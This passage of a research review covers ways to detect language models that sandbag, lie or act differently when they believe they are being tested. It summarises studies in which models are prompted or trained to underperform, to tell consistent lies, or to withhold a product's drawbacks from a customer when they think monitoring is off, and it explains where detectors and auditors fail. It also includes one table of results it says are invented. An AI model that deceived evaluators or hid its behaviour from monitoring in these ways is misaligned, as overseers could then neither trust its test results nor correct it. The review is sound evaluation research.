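The single-cluster rate of 28.5% is only a proxy for the false-positive rate, because nobody has established which TruthfulQA questions these models had seen. If they had seen some, the rate on clean questions could be lower. The rate could be higher on an easier test or one with shorter answers. It applies only to a detector that uses the same rule, so it doesn't carry over to CDD.

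The assumed 90% detection rate is also generous, because Sela's experiments showed that light contamination often leaves answers as varied as before. If the detector caught only 28.5% of the contaminated questions, the same share as it wrongly flagged among clean ones, flagged questions would be no more likely to be contaminated than unflagged ones. Below that rate, they would be less likely to be.

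To measure the detector's real false-positive rate, an evaluator would have to write new questions that match the test in difficulty and answer length, then give them to the same model with the same settings. Even if the detector flagged none of the new questions, the evaluator would need about 300 of them to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%.

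## Deliberate underperformance and narrow answer patterns

Uniform answers can accompany scores that are too low as well as too high. A model that sandbags has to get some questions wrong on purpose, and a simple way to do that is to ignore the question when picking an answer. Clinicians who assess memory loss and brain injury have faced a similar problem for decades, because some patients fake or exaggerate their symptoms.

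### Scoring worse than a guesser

A symptom validity test typically gives a patient two options per question, such as a picture the patient saw earlier and a new one. Someone with no memory of the pictures has to guess and should get about half right. On 50 questions, guessing produces 16 or fewer correct answers less than 1% of the time, so a patient who scores that low has probably recognized the right pictures and avoided them.

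Below-chance scores are strong evidence of faking, but few people who fake an impairment produce them. Jon-Paul Cacioli notes in *Below-Chance Blindness* that clinicians therefore combine several tests.

Cacioli's pilot study tested whether small language models would score below chance when told to underperform. Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3.5-mini each answered 500 questions in physics, law, psychology and economics from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Every question had ten options, so a guesser would get about 50 right. Cacioli decided in advance that the idea would pass if at least three of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below chance, meaning roughly 30 correct answers or fewer.

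None of the 12 did. The lowest score was Llama's 15.6% in law. Qwen and Phi largely ignored the instruction and kept their honest answers on 61% to 89% of the questions, depending on the subject. Llama changed its answers, but mostly by shifting toward options E and F, regardless of which option was correct. On physics questions whose correct answer was E, its accuracy rose by 33 points after it was told to do badly.

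The models evidently didn't treat "deliberately underperform" as an instruction to find the right answer and avoid it. When Cacioli asked for the least likely answer instead, Qwen averaged 5.7% correct across the four subjects and Phi 5.0%, on about 670 questions each. Guessing would almost never produce scores that low. Qwen and Phi could therefore avoid right answers, but they didn't do so when told to underperform. Llama did underperform when told to, but it stayed above 10% in every subject when asked for the least likely answer, so it seemed unable to avoid right answers reliably.

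### Counting the positions a model picks

Llama's shift toward E and F suggested a different test, based on response-position entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its answers over the option positions. Cacioli divides the entropy by ln 10, its maximum for ten options, so the score is 1 when a model picks all ten positions equally often and 0 when it always picks the same one. A model that used only five positions, equally often, would score 0.70.

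The pilot kept MMLU-Pro's original option order, so Llama might have favored E and F because of what the test's writers tended to put there. To check this, Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, gave the same three models the same 2,000 questions, with honest and underperforming instructions and with original and rotated options. Cacioli registered the hypotheses and thresholds publicly before collecting the data. A model qualified for the main analysis only if its entropy fell below 0.90 and its accuracy dropped significantly, by at least 5 points:

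| Model | Entropy, honest | Entropy, underperforming | Accuracy, honest | Accuracy, underperforming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.972 | 0.681 | 38.0% | 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.969 | 0.974 | 45.1% | 43.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.988 | 0.983 | 43.0% | 40.5% |

Only Llama qualified. Its entropy fell by the equivalent of going from about nine equally common positions to about five. Qwen and Phi again mostly didn't comply, so their high entropy is not evidence of whether the measure would catch them if they did.

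In the pilot, Llama's entropy was 0.793 when it was told to underperform. Both studies used the same questions and greedy decoding, so a smaller detail, such as the wording of the prompt, probably explains the difference between their results. An evaluator should therefore expect the size of the drop to vary even for one model on one test.

Cacioli rotated each question's options by a random number of places, so that an option at C might move to G. If Llama had been selecting particular content, its answers should have moved with that content, but their overall distribution barely changed. The share of E answers went from 51.2% to 49.9%, F from 17.2% to 17.5% and G from 12.1% to 12.8%. Moving 2.5% of the answers would have made the distributions before and after rotation identical, compared with 48.1% for the honest and underperforming distributions. Rotation had almost no effect on accuracy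 under honest instructions.

Llama's choices still depended partly on content. A model that ignored the questions would score about 10%, and Llama scored 21.7%. After the rotation, it was right 72.1% of the time when the correct answer was at E, well above the 50% expected from its general preference for E. When the correct answer was at A, it was right only 4.3% of the time.

### Low variability across questions but not across samples

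Cacioli had also planned a test of individual questions, which failed. If Llama was choosing by position, it should have given the same letter before and after the rotation on more than half of the questions, but it did so on 37.3%. On another 19.7%, it picked the same answer under a new letter, and on the remaining 43.0% it did neither.

The 50% threshold was probably too high. But Cacioli compares the result with a chance rate of 10%, which is too low for a model that picks E half the time. If Llama's two answers to each question had been drawn independently from its overall distributions, the letters would have matched about 31% of the time and the content about 8% of the time. The letters actually matched only slightly more often than that, while the content matched more than twice as often. Llama clearly prefers certain positions across the whole test, but this preference predicts little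 about its answers to any single question.

The registered plan called for resampling if the result was unclear. Cacioli drew five answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7 and found that, on average, only 47.4% of them matched the most common answer to that question. Five random guesses among ten options would average about 36%. The overall distribution of answers kept its shape, with E and F still the most common.

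Llama's answers varied little across test items but a lot across repeated samples of the same question. An evaluator who resampled one question at a time would have seen varied answers and might have concluded that nothing was wrong. Detectors that look for repeated answers to one prompt, such as CDD, would probably have missed this kind of underperformance.

Cacioli didn't resample Llama under honest instructions, so the study can't show whether underperforming raised or lowered the variability of its answers. Pinhanez and colleagues found that the same model gave stable answers to half of the questions on MMLU-Redux, even at a temperature of 1. This hints that underperforming raised variability, although their test was easier and had fewer answer options.

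### How the pattern depends on the instruction

A third study, Cacioli's *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (2026), gave the same 2,000 questions to Llama 3 8B and the newer Llama 3.1 8B under honest instructions and six different instructions to do badly. These are the results for the honest instructions and four of the others:

| Instruction | Accuracy, Llama 3 | Entropy, Llama 3 | Accuracy, Llama 3.1 | Entropy, Llama 3.1 |
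|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | 38.4% | 0.971 | 40.8% | 0.983 |
| Vague request to do worse | 29.9% | 0.922 | 32.6% | 0.921 |
| Explicit request to underperform | 21.7% | 0.696 | 22.3% | 0.597 |
| Find the likely answer, then avoid it | 9.9% | 0.006 | 12.8% | 0.202 |
| Pick the least likely answer | 16.9% | 0.803 | 18.4% | 0.621 |

The vague request lowered accuracy by more than 8 points but left entropy above the 0.90 cut-off for both models, so the test would not have detected the underperformance. The models still did better on the questions that had been easy for them under honest instructions, and their answers looked much like those of slightly weaker models.

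The two-step instruction had the opposite effect. Llama 3 picked option I on 99.9% of the questions, and it picked the same letter when the prompt described the answer format but contained no question. The instruction was probably too complicated for models of this size, so they gave a default answer. Near-zero entropy can therefore mean that a model has failed to follow its instructions rather than that it is deliberately underperforming.

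Response-position entropy also can't show that answers are meaningless. When explicitly asked to underperform, both models still scored higher on easier questions, even though one letter made up about half of Llama 3's answers and almost two thirds of Llama 3.1's. Cacioli recommends checking whether accuracy varies with question difficulty before discarding a model's results.

### The auditing games

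The Llama experiments compared honest and underperforming answers from the same model, but a real auditor doesn't know which models are underperforming. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) recreated this situation with two teams of three or four people. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform under certain conditions. The other team had to identify those models without knowing how many there were. It could compare each model with a weaker one that it knew was harmless.

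In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to study the models but could not train them. They classified one of the five correctly. They flagged all three harmless models, and the only model they called fit for deployment was underperforming. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly.

The auditors used most of the methods below during the game. The researchers tried adding random noise only afterwards, and some of the other results also come from that later analysis, when everyone knew which models were underperforming:

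| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading the model's answers and reasoning | Missed one underperforming model and raised false alarms about harmless ones |
| Trying different prompts | Improved some harmless models' scores as much as those of underperforming models |
| Asking the model about itself | Underperforming models incriminated themselves no more often than harmless ones |
| Deception probes, which classify a model's internal activity | Correctly gave one underperforming model high scores on many tests, but also raised false alarms |
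| Adding random noise to the model's parameters | Tended to help more on tests where a model was underperforming, but not consistently |
| Training on one correct answer from the same test | Restored both underperforming models' full performance, but also improved some harmless models |
| Training on one correct answer from another test | Helped with the model that underperformed broadly, but not with the one that did so on a single test |

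Training on a correct answer worked best, but the size of the improvement did not reliably show how much a model had been underperforming. One model gained about 35 points on a hacking test, although it had been underperforming by only 13. Another, which was not deliberately underperforming, gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing underperformance may be easier than detecting it. An evaluator could train every model this way before measuring its abilities, without having to identify which ones were underperforming.

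The auditors had false alarms as well as misses. One harmless model behaved the same as the known harmless model they used for comparison, yet they put the chance that it was underperforming at 95%. They had expected a more capable model and found its ordinary mistakes suspicious. The scoring rules may have encouraged such confident estimates, since the auditors could win only by giving at least 90% to each underperforming model. With five models and one team of auditors, the game can't provide reliable error rates, but it shows how easily auditors looking for odd behavior can find it in a normal model.

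Response-position entropy wasn't among the methods in the game. It would have been of limited use because three of the five tests, on coding, hacking and tic-tac-toe, had no lettered options to count.

### Failing the wrong questions

Another way to look for odd patterns across a test is to ask whether a model fails the questions it should have found easy. Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, makes this precise. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, estimate the probability that a model passes a question as

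P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. A person-fit statistic measures how likely the model's pattern of passes and failures is, given its estimated ability. The study's version takes the log-probability of the whole pattern, subtracts the expected log-probability, and divides by the log-probability's standard deviation.

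For example, suppose that a model has a 90%, 80%, 30% and 10% chance, respectively, of answering four questions correctly. Its person-fit score is 0.8 if it gets only the first two right and −4.9 if it gets only the last two right. Both patterns give two correct answers, but the second is very improbable for a model of that ability.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse, with each refusal counted as a pass. They told models that they were being evaluated and should behave with maximum caution. They call this sandbagging, but it raises a safety score by hiding a model's normal willingness to comply rather than an ability, so the results apply to capability tests only by analogy.

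They set the cut-off so that 10% of 171 ordinary models, or about 17, would fail. These are the shares of cautious runs that fell below it:

| When the model was extra cautious | Flagged by person-fit |
|---|---|
| Only on its weakest category of harm | 90% |
| Only when a trigger phrase appeared | 97% |
| On every question | 35% |

The person-fit test works when a model changes its behavior on some questions, because its results on those questions no longer fit the rest. A model that changes its behavior on every question looks like an ordinary model with a different level of ability. The detection rate in that case also varied widely with the prompt, from 18% and 20% with two versions to 70% with a third.

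Comparing a model with its own past closes much of this gap. When the researchers re-estimated ability from 40 questions and compared it with an earlier estimate, they caught 84% of the runs in which the model was cautious throughout. Together, the two tests caught 94% to 97% of runs of every kind. The earlier estimate must come from when the model was behaving normally, and an evaluator of a new model may not have one. Flagging a model that fails either test also gives a combined false-positive rate of at least 10%.

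Person-fit and response-position entropy should complement each other on multiple-choice tests. A model that answers mostly by position will fail some easy questions and pass some hard ones by luck, which should lower its person-fit score. But neither measure is likely to detect the response to Cacioli's vague request, where answers stayed evenly spread across positions and accuracy stayed higher on easy questions.

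### Variability across wordings points the other way

Some researchers treat high variability as the sign of sandbagging. *Same Question, Different Lies* proposes that a model that lacks an ability fails in the same way each time an evaluator paraphrases a question, while a model that is pretending has to choose how to appear weak each time, and its choices may not match. The paper's method, Cross-Context Consistency, measures how much the answers differ in meaning across versions of a question.

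*When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, a related study by some of the same researchers (Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues), reports that this method caught 67% of sandbagging cases with a false-positive rate of 5%. It also shows that such figures can easily mislead. A detector trained on numerical representations of honest and deceptive answers caught 89% of cases when the answers came from different models but only 2% when they came from the same model, because it had learned to recognize the models instead of the deception.

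The idea conflicts with the prediction that a model might sandbag by always giving a fixed default answer. Such a model would be very consistent across wordings, so this method could misclassify it as one that really lacks the ability, but response-position entropy would easily detect it. Low variability can therefore be evidence for or against sandbagging, depending on the kind of variability and how the model underperforms.

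### False alarms that remain unmeasured

Cacioli states that the false-positive rate of response-position entropy is unknown. Other unusual or high-pressure prompts might narrow a model's choices without any intent to underperform. In a small check in the third study, the two Llama models either picked any option they liked or answered nonsense questions with real options. None of the four results fell below 0.90, though the lowest was close, at 0.907. Even with no false alarms in four trials, the true rate could be as high as 53%. Lowering that limit to 5% would take about 60 trials without a false alarm.

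The right cut-off also depends on the test. On a 20-question test with ten options, a model choosing positions at random would average an entropy of about 0.90, because 20 random answers rarely spread evenly over ten positions. If most of the correct answers are at B and C, even a perfect model would have low entropy. Many models also favor certain positions when they are unsure. Shuffling the options and comparing the model with others on the same test would remove some of these false alarms.

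Related methods give little reason to assume the rate is low. Cacioli (2026), in *Before You Interpret the Profile*, adapted clinical validity checks to models' reports of their own confidence and classed four of 20 leading models as invalid. Those results concern confidence rather than answer positions, but they suggest that odd response patterns are common among ordinary models. Asking models directly can also mislead. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that the ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed on three of 11 questions about sandbagging, and Llama 3.1 8B on six.

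The researchers set person-fit's false-positive rate at 10% on HarmBench. Finding its rate on tests of dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or biology, would require giving those tests to ordinary models. The method of training on a correct answer also has no established false-positive rate, because the auditing games included only a handful of harmless models.

### From obedient small models to capable ones

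All the evidence on response-position entropy as a sign of sandbagging comes from two related 8-billion-parameter Llama models that were prompted to underperform. Cacioli suggests that the measure may work less well on more sophisticated models. The evidence supports this, because Llama chose answers by position when it couldn't reliably avoid the right answer, and a more capable model has less need to do that.

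Larger models can avoid right answers often enough to score far below chance. Chaudhary (2026), in *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, reports that induced underperformance reduced accuracy on multiple-choice arithmetic to 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 8% for Llama 3.3 70B. On MMLU, their accuracy fell only to 68% and 33%. Below-chance testing may therefore be more useful for capable models than Cacioli's pilot suggests, at least on easy questions. It still wouldn't catch a model whose accuracy drops only to chance. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a model that other researchers trained to do badly on multiple-choice questions, and its accuracy was near random. The study's method flagged the model from its internal activity, which outside evaluators often can't access.

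Newer models can also underperform selectively when prompted to. In *Playing Dumb*, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro followed an instruction to fail only on questions that looked like tests, and their accuracy was more than 50% lower on formally worded questions than on casually worded ones.

If a model chose to underperform, the evaluator would also have no honest run to compare it with. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that sandbagging is defined relative to a model's true capability, which may be unknown. Llama's entropy of 0.681 was striking mainly because its honest entropy was 0.972. An evaluator could instead use the model's answers on harmless tests as a baseline, if those tests are similarly difficult and have the same number of options.

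Evidence from real evaluations is limited. Bloom and Taylor, in *White Box Control at UK AISI*, report no overt signs of sandbagging in the UK AI Security Institute's recent testing runs. This is mildly reassuring, but the auditing games showed that people at the same institute could miss a model that others had trained to underperform.

An even spread of answer positions is very weak evidence that a capable model was trying its best. A strong preference for one position is more informative, and gives the evaluator good reason to shuffle the options, retest the model and measure how much its score rises after training on a correct answer.

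## Consistency as a test for lying and for scripted behavior under evaluation

Besides hiding what it can do, a model might lie, or it might behave well only because a prompt looks like a test. Comparing repeated answers could help expose either problem. However, most such methods treat disagreement between answers as the warning sign, so they would miss a model that repeats the same lie every time.

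### Disagreement as a sign of invented facts

The best-known methods look for hallucinations, which are false or unfounded statements that a model makes up. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, reasoned that a model will repeat a fact it has learned, while invented details will change from sample to sample. The most accurate version of their method has four steps:

1. Have the model write a passage at temperature zero.
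2. Draw 20 more passages from the same prompt at a temperature of 1.
3. For each sentence in the first passage, ask a language model whether each of the 20 samples supports it.
4. Count every "yes" as 0 and every "no" as 1, and take the average. A high score suggests that the model invented the sentence.

For example, if only three of the 20 samples support a sentence about someone's birthplace, the sentence scores 0.85.

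Manakul and colleagues tested this on 238 Wikipedia-style passages by GPT-3, which is now long out of date. Human annotators judged 73% of the 1,908 sentences to be at least partly wrong. The researchers scored each method's ability to find these sentences by the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing would score 73%, the share of sentences that were wrong. The best measure based on GPT-3's token probabilities scored 88%, and SelfCheckGPT scored 93%.

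Semantic entropy, described earlier, applies the same idea to ten sampled answers to a question, grouped into clusters by meaning. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. These answers look almost the same but differ in meaning, so they form separate clusters and the entropy is high.

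Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.79. Ordinary entropy, which treats every phrasing as a different answer, scored 0.69. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into individual claims. They then had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question.

### Errors and lies that every sample repeats

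Neither method can detect a false statement that the model makes every time. If all 20 samples give the same wrong birthplace, the sentence gets a SelfCheckGPT score of zero, the same as a true sentence would. Farquhar and colleagues say their method isn't meant for errors learned from bad training data, lies told in pursuit of a reward or systematic failures of reasoning.

A comparison by Manakul and colleagues suggests that errors repeated across samples matter. They tried to find completely false sentences in passages that weren't entirely made up. SelfCheckGPT scored 53% when it checked the sentences against other samples, and the score rose to 65% when they used the start of the real Wikipedia article instead. Repeated errors could explain part of the difference, although a real article is a better reference in other ways too.

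Liu tested sampling-based detection on TruthfulQA questions for which all ten answers formed a single cluster. The AUROC was exactly 0.5, because every such question has an entropy of zero and the detector cannot rank them. Entropy calculated from the model's token probabilities did slightly better, at 0.60. Sampling is therefore seriously limited for tuned models, some of which often give answers that all mean the same thing.

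Rewording the question can catch some repeated errors. *SAC3* (2023) describes a model that claims 3691 is divisible by 7 and 19. The number is prime, and the model gets this right when the question is reworded. But rewording helps only if the error depends on the wording, and a model that lies for a reason might give the same false answer to every version of the question.

Models can also stick to a lie during a conversation. *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, with a system prompt that told it to deceive, lied on 309 of 583 questions it could normally answer. It lied again on 226 of the follow-up questions, and 198 of those second lies (88%) were consistent with the first lie. Across five combinations of model and instruction, the consistency rate ranged from 59% to 88%.

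These follow-up answers aren't independent samples, because the model's context normally includes its earlier answer. They resemble a human liar's repetitions of a prepared story, and don't show whether the model would tell the same lie in a new conversation.

### Asking unrelated questions after a suspected lie

In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) developed a lie detector that doesn't depend on whether a model's answers agree with each other. They count a wrong answer as a lie if the model answers the same question correctly under an ordinary prompt. GPT-3.5 reaffirmed these lies more than 80% of the time when questioned further, so looking for contradictions would have missed most of them.

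Their detector instead uses 48 fixed yes-or-no questions, which the evaluator asks after the suspected lie. Of these, 24 are about lying, such as "Does it sometimes feel good to lie?", and 10 are factual, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia. The other 14 are ambiguous or meaningless, including a request to pick randomly between yes and no. After each question, the evaluator resets the conversation to the point just after the suspected lie, so that the answers don't influence one another.

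A logistic regression then turns the 48 answers into a probability of lying. If x_i is 1 for a "yes" to question i and 0 for a "no", then

P(lie) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w_0 + Σ_i w_i x_i)))

where the weights w come from training on known lies and honest answers. Suppose there are only three questions, with weights of 2, −1 and 1.5, and w_0 is −1. A model that answers no, yes and no has a 12% probability of having lied, while one that answers yes, no and yes has a 92% probability. Both models might give exactly the same three answers every time. The detector cares about which answers they give, not how much those answers vary.

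Pacchiardi and colleagues trained the detector only on GPT-3.5, using 1,792 of the 2,560 lies and honest answers they had collected. They then tested it on other kinds of lies and other models without retraining it:

| Type of lie | AUC |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, new instructions to lie | 0.99 |
| Role-play in which lying serves a goal | 0.76 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion | 0.42 |
| Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, told to lie | 0.88 and 0.80 |
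| Four versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned to lie | 0.94–1.00 |
| Five versions of LLaMA 7B fine-tuned to lie | 0.46–1.00 |

The detector works surprisingly well on many lies it wasn't trained on, but it may be detecting how likely the model is to lie in its next answers rather than the lie it has already told. The detector's output correlated strongly (0.84 to 0.96) with that likelihood. It can therefore miss a model that lies once and is then told to be truthful, and wrongly flag an honest model whose instructions make it likely to lie later.

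Later research has been less encouraging. For *Did you lie?*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute trained 13 models to hide something and checked that the models' written reasoning revealed it. One model, trained to assume its user was female, used feminine French grammar when translating the user's sentences but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

The researchers tested three detectors that use token probabilities or internal activity, one of which follows Pacchiardi and colleagues' approach. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and on honest answers, where guessing would score 0.50. The detectors' median scores were 0.81 to 0.85 when the original models were prompted to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the models trained to lie. A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but the comparison favors this method because the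 researchers had used the same reasoning to confirm that the models were lying.

### Do deceptive answers vary more?

A few recent studies compare the stability of honest and deceptive answers. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families everyday dilemmas with an honest option and a deceptive one. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost the user a raise. They drew five answers to each dilemma at a temperature of 1 and checked how often the other four differed from the first. Deceptive answers flipped to honest ones much more often than the reverse. The same happened when they paraphrased the dilemmas.

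Yuan and colleagues conclude that deception is less stable than honesty. But the models preferred the honest option about 80% of the time even without reasoning first, and that preference alone would produce a large difference in flip rates. Suppose a model answers 100 dilemmas twice and is honest on 80 of them the first time. Both answers come from the same probabilities, so the model should switch in each direction about equally often. If it switches ten answers each way, 50% of the deceptive answers flip (10 of 20), compared with 12.5% of the honest ones (10 of 80). The ratio would still be four to one if the model switched more or less often.

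Their measurements inside the models are better evidence. For pairs of answers that reached the same conclusion, the researchers moved gradually from one answer's internal representation to the other's. Gemma 3 12B kept favoring that conclusion all the way for all 192 honest pairs, but for only 161 of 192 deceptive pairs. Qwen3 4B showed no such difference until the researchers added noise, and then only a small one. This suggests that deceptive conclusions can be more fragile in some models, but it doesn't show that a model's lies vary more when an evaluator resamples them. The models were also recommending deception to a user rather than lying themselves.

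Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, examined token probabilities in three open models and found that the effect of instructions to lie differed from model to model. These probabilities measure a model's certainty about each token in one answer, which is related to, but different from, how much its answers vary across samples.

Asking the model how likely its own answer was to be true worked better. For unrequested deception, low ratings identified deceptive answers with AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.88 for Qwen3-32B on two benchmarks, and 0.72 and 0.83 for GLM-4.7-Flash. But the method can fail when a model has learned in training to give false answers. One version of Qwen2.5-72B answered falsely whenever a prompt contained a female name, and rated those answers as 87% likely to be true on average. Its ratings and token probabilities were close to useless for telling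 false answers from correct ones.

These studies therefore do not establish whether deceptive answers vary more or less than honest ones. The only one that resampled answers found more variability in deceptive answers, but their rarity can explain that result.

### How well models recognize tests

Scripted behavior under evaluation requires a model to respond to some sign that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could spot such signs in 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about whether a transcript came from a test. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. According to Li and colleagues, Needham and colleagues (2025) found AUROCs of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic tasks in an earlier benchmark.

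Both benchmarks use direct questions, so they measure what the model can recognize rather than what it considers unprompted. Models may also rely on superficial clues. In Li and colleagues' data, all judges rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models, and the writer's identity explained 11% of the variance in scores.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) separates the format of a prompt from its origin by including real requests formatted like benchmark questions. The best open model's AUROC was only 0.62 on this test, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.64 to 0.49. Some models that seemed to recognize tests were mostly recognizing multiple-choice formatting and similar features.

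Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. So far, Anthropic has seen only modest effects on behavior. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tracks "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. OpenAI warns that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

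Counting such remarks can underestimate awareness, since a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. The count also doesn't show how recognizing a test affects the model's behavior. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.

### Changing what a model believes about a test

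Experiments that change a model's apparent belief give better evidence of cause and effect. In *Propensities Please*, researchers told Kimi K2.6 to maximize sales, but to hide this goal unless it was confident nobody was watching. Kimi then played a sales assistant whose customer asked about a product's drawbacks. When a memo said monitoring was switched off, Kimi withheld the drawbacks only 11% of the time, and it often disclosed them because it suspected a trap. After the researchers fine-tuned it on invented documents that made the memo more believable, the rate rose to 90%. Without the memo in the prompt, fine-tuning changed the rate little.

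Across their experiments, the difference between monitored and unmonitored behavior widened by 24 to 68 percentage points. But the researchers had set up most of these models to behave differently when unobserved. None of the 13 open reasoning models they tried without such instructions did so reliably.

Models don't always become more cautious when they believe they are being tested. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that, when a model's reasoning mentioned a test, it complied with 57% of requests if it thought the test was of capabilities, but only 25% if it thought the test was of safety. Inserting either idea into the reasoning also shifted compliance, so the effect appears to be causal. Similarly, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* reports that calling a harmful request hypothetical reduced outright refusals by 5.8 percentage points.

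All of these results concern average behavior, such as how often a model refuses, complies or withholds information. If a model is following a script, its answers should also be more alike, but no known study has measured whether answers become more alike when a model believes it is being tested.

Average rates can't fill this gap. For one prompt and a behavior that either occurs or doesn't, the variance across samples is p(1 − p), where p is the rate. When Kimi's rate of withholding information rose from 11% to 90%, the variance only fell from 0.098 to 0.090. Its usual behavior had reversed, but its choice was about as predictable as before. An average over many prompts is even less informative, because a refusal rate of 50% could mean that the model refuses each request half the time, or that it always refuses half of the requests and never the others.

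### Comparing matched prompts

To test for a script, an evaluator could give a model the same tasks in prompts that do and don't look like tests, then compare both the average behavior and the spread of the answers:

1. Choose a varied set of tasks, such as 50 questions from customers.
2. Put each task into several prompts that suggest a test and several that suggest ordinary use, without changing the task itself.
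3. Check that the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart.
4. Draw the same number of answers to every prompt, with the same temperature and length limit.
5. For each task, compare how often the behavior occurs and how similar the answers are.

Parts of this design already exist. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* rewrites 371 test-like role-playing prompts to resemble real use and compares the paired outputs. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) takes real tasks from the institute's own use of the coding tool Claude Code, which helps separate the model's suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. If a task looks like a test even in real use, the model should react to it the same way there, so the evaluation is still representative.

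Using several prompts of each kind matters because a single pair can mislead. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) placed identical task text in 36 wordings that suggested either a test or real use, then measured how a statistic of the models' internal activity changed with model size. The correlation with size depended heavily on the wording, and the range of results included both values published by earlier studies. Some ordinary prompts should also use a benchmark-like layout, since a rigid format could by itself make answers more uniform.

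The table shows invented results for three models that answer a customer's question about a product's drawbacks. Each model answers each prompt 50 times. The last column shows the share of pairs of honest answers with nearly identical wording.

| Model and prompt | Honest answers | Nearly identical pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All three models, ordinary prompt | 45 of 50 | 4% |
| Model A, test-like prompt | 45 of 50 | 60% |
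| Model B, test-like prompt | 50 of 50 | 4% |
| Model C, test-like prompt | 50 of 50 | 60% |

Model A is no more honest on the test than in ordinary use, but its answers become much more alike, so comparing average honesty would miss the change. Model B becomes more honest on the test, so its results would overstate its honesty in ordinary use, even though its wording doesn't look rehearsed. Model C becomes more honest on the test, and its answers also become more alike.

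The last column includes only honest answers because a change in the average can affect the overall spread. If honest and dishonest answers each form one meaning cluster, Model B's entropy falls from 0.33 to zero on the test-like prompt. It falls only because the five dishonest answers disappeared, while the honest answers are as varied as before.

The evaluator should also count tasks rather than individual answers, because 50 answers to one question are weak evidence about other questions. If the test-like prompts had no effect on spread, each of the 50 tasks would be equally likely to show more spread or less. At least 33 tasks would have to change in the same direction to be significant at the usual 5% level.

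Even a clear result wouldn't prove that the model was trying to deceive anyone. A fixed refusal, for example, may only reflect what training rewarded. Liu cites a 2025 audit by Stanusch and colleagues, which found that safety filters produce identical refusals in commercial chatbots. Such a refusal is scripted, but it doesn't require an intent to deceive and may not depend on the model recognizing a test.

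Comparing a model's answers to test-like and ordinary versions of a request can help show what triggers a refusal. If the model gives the same refusal to both, the trigger is probably the request itself. If it refuses only the test-like version, it may have recognized a test, or it may just be reacting to blunter wording. The evaluator could check by making the ordinary version equally blunt.

Finding no difference is harder to interpret, because the model may have treated both prompts as tests. Kimi often treated the prompt as a test when the memo stated that monitoring was off. An evaluator could instead keep the prompt fixed and steer the model's internal activity toward or away from test awareness, as *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* does with open models. The evaluator could then resample from exactly the same text in both conditions, although the intervention itself might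 make the answers more or less varied.
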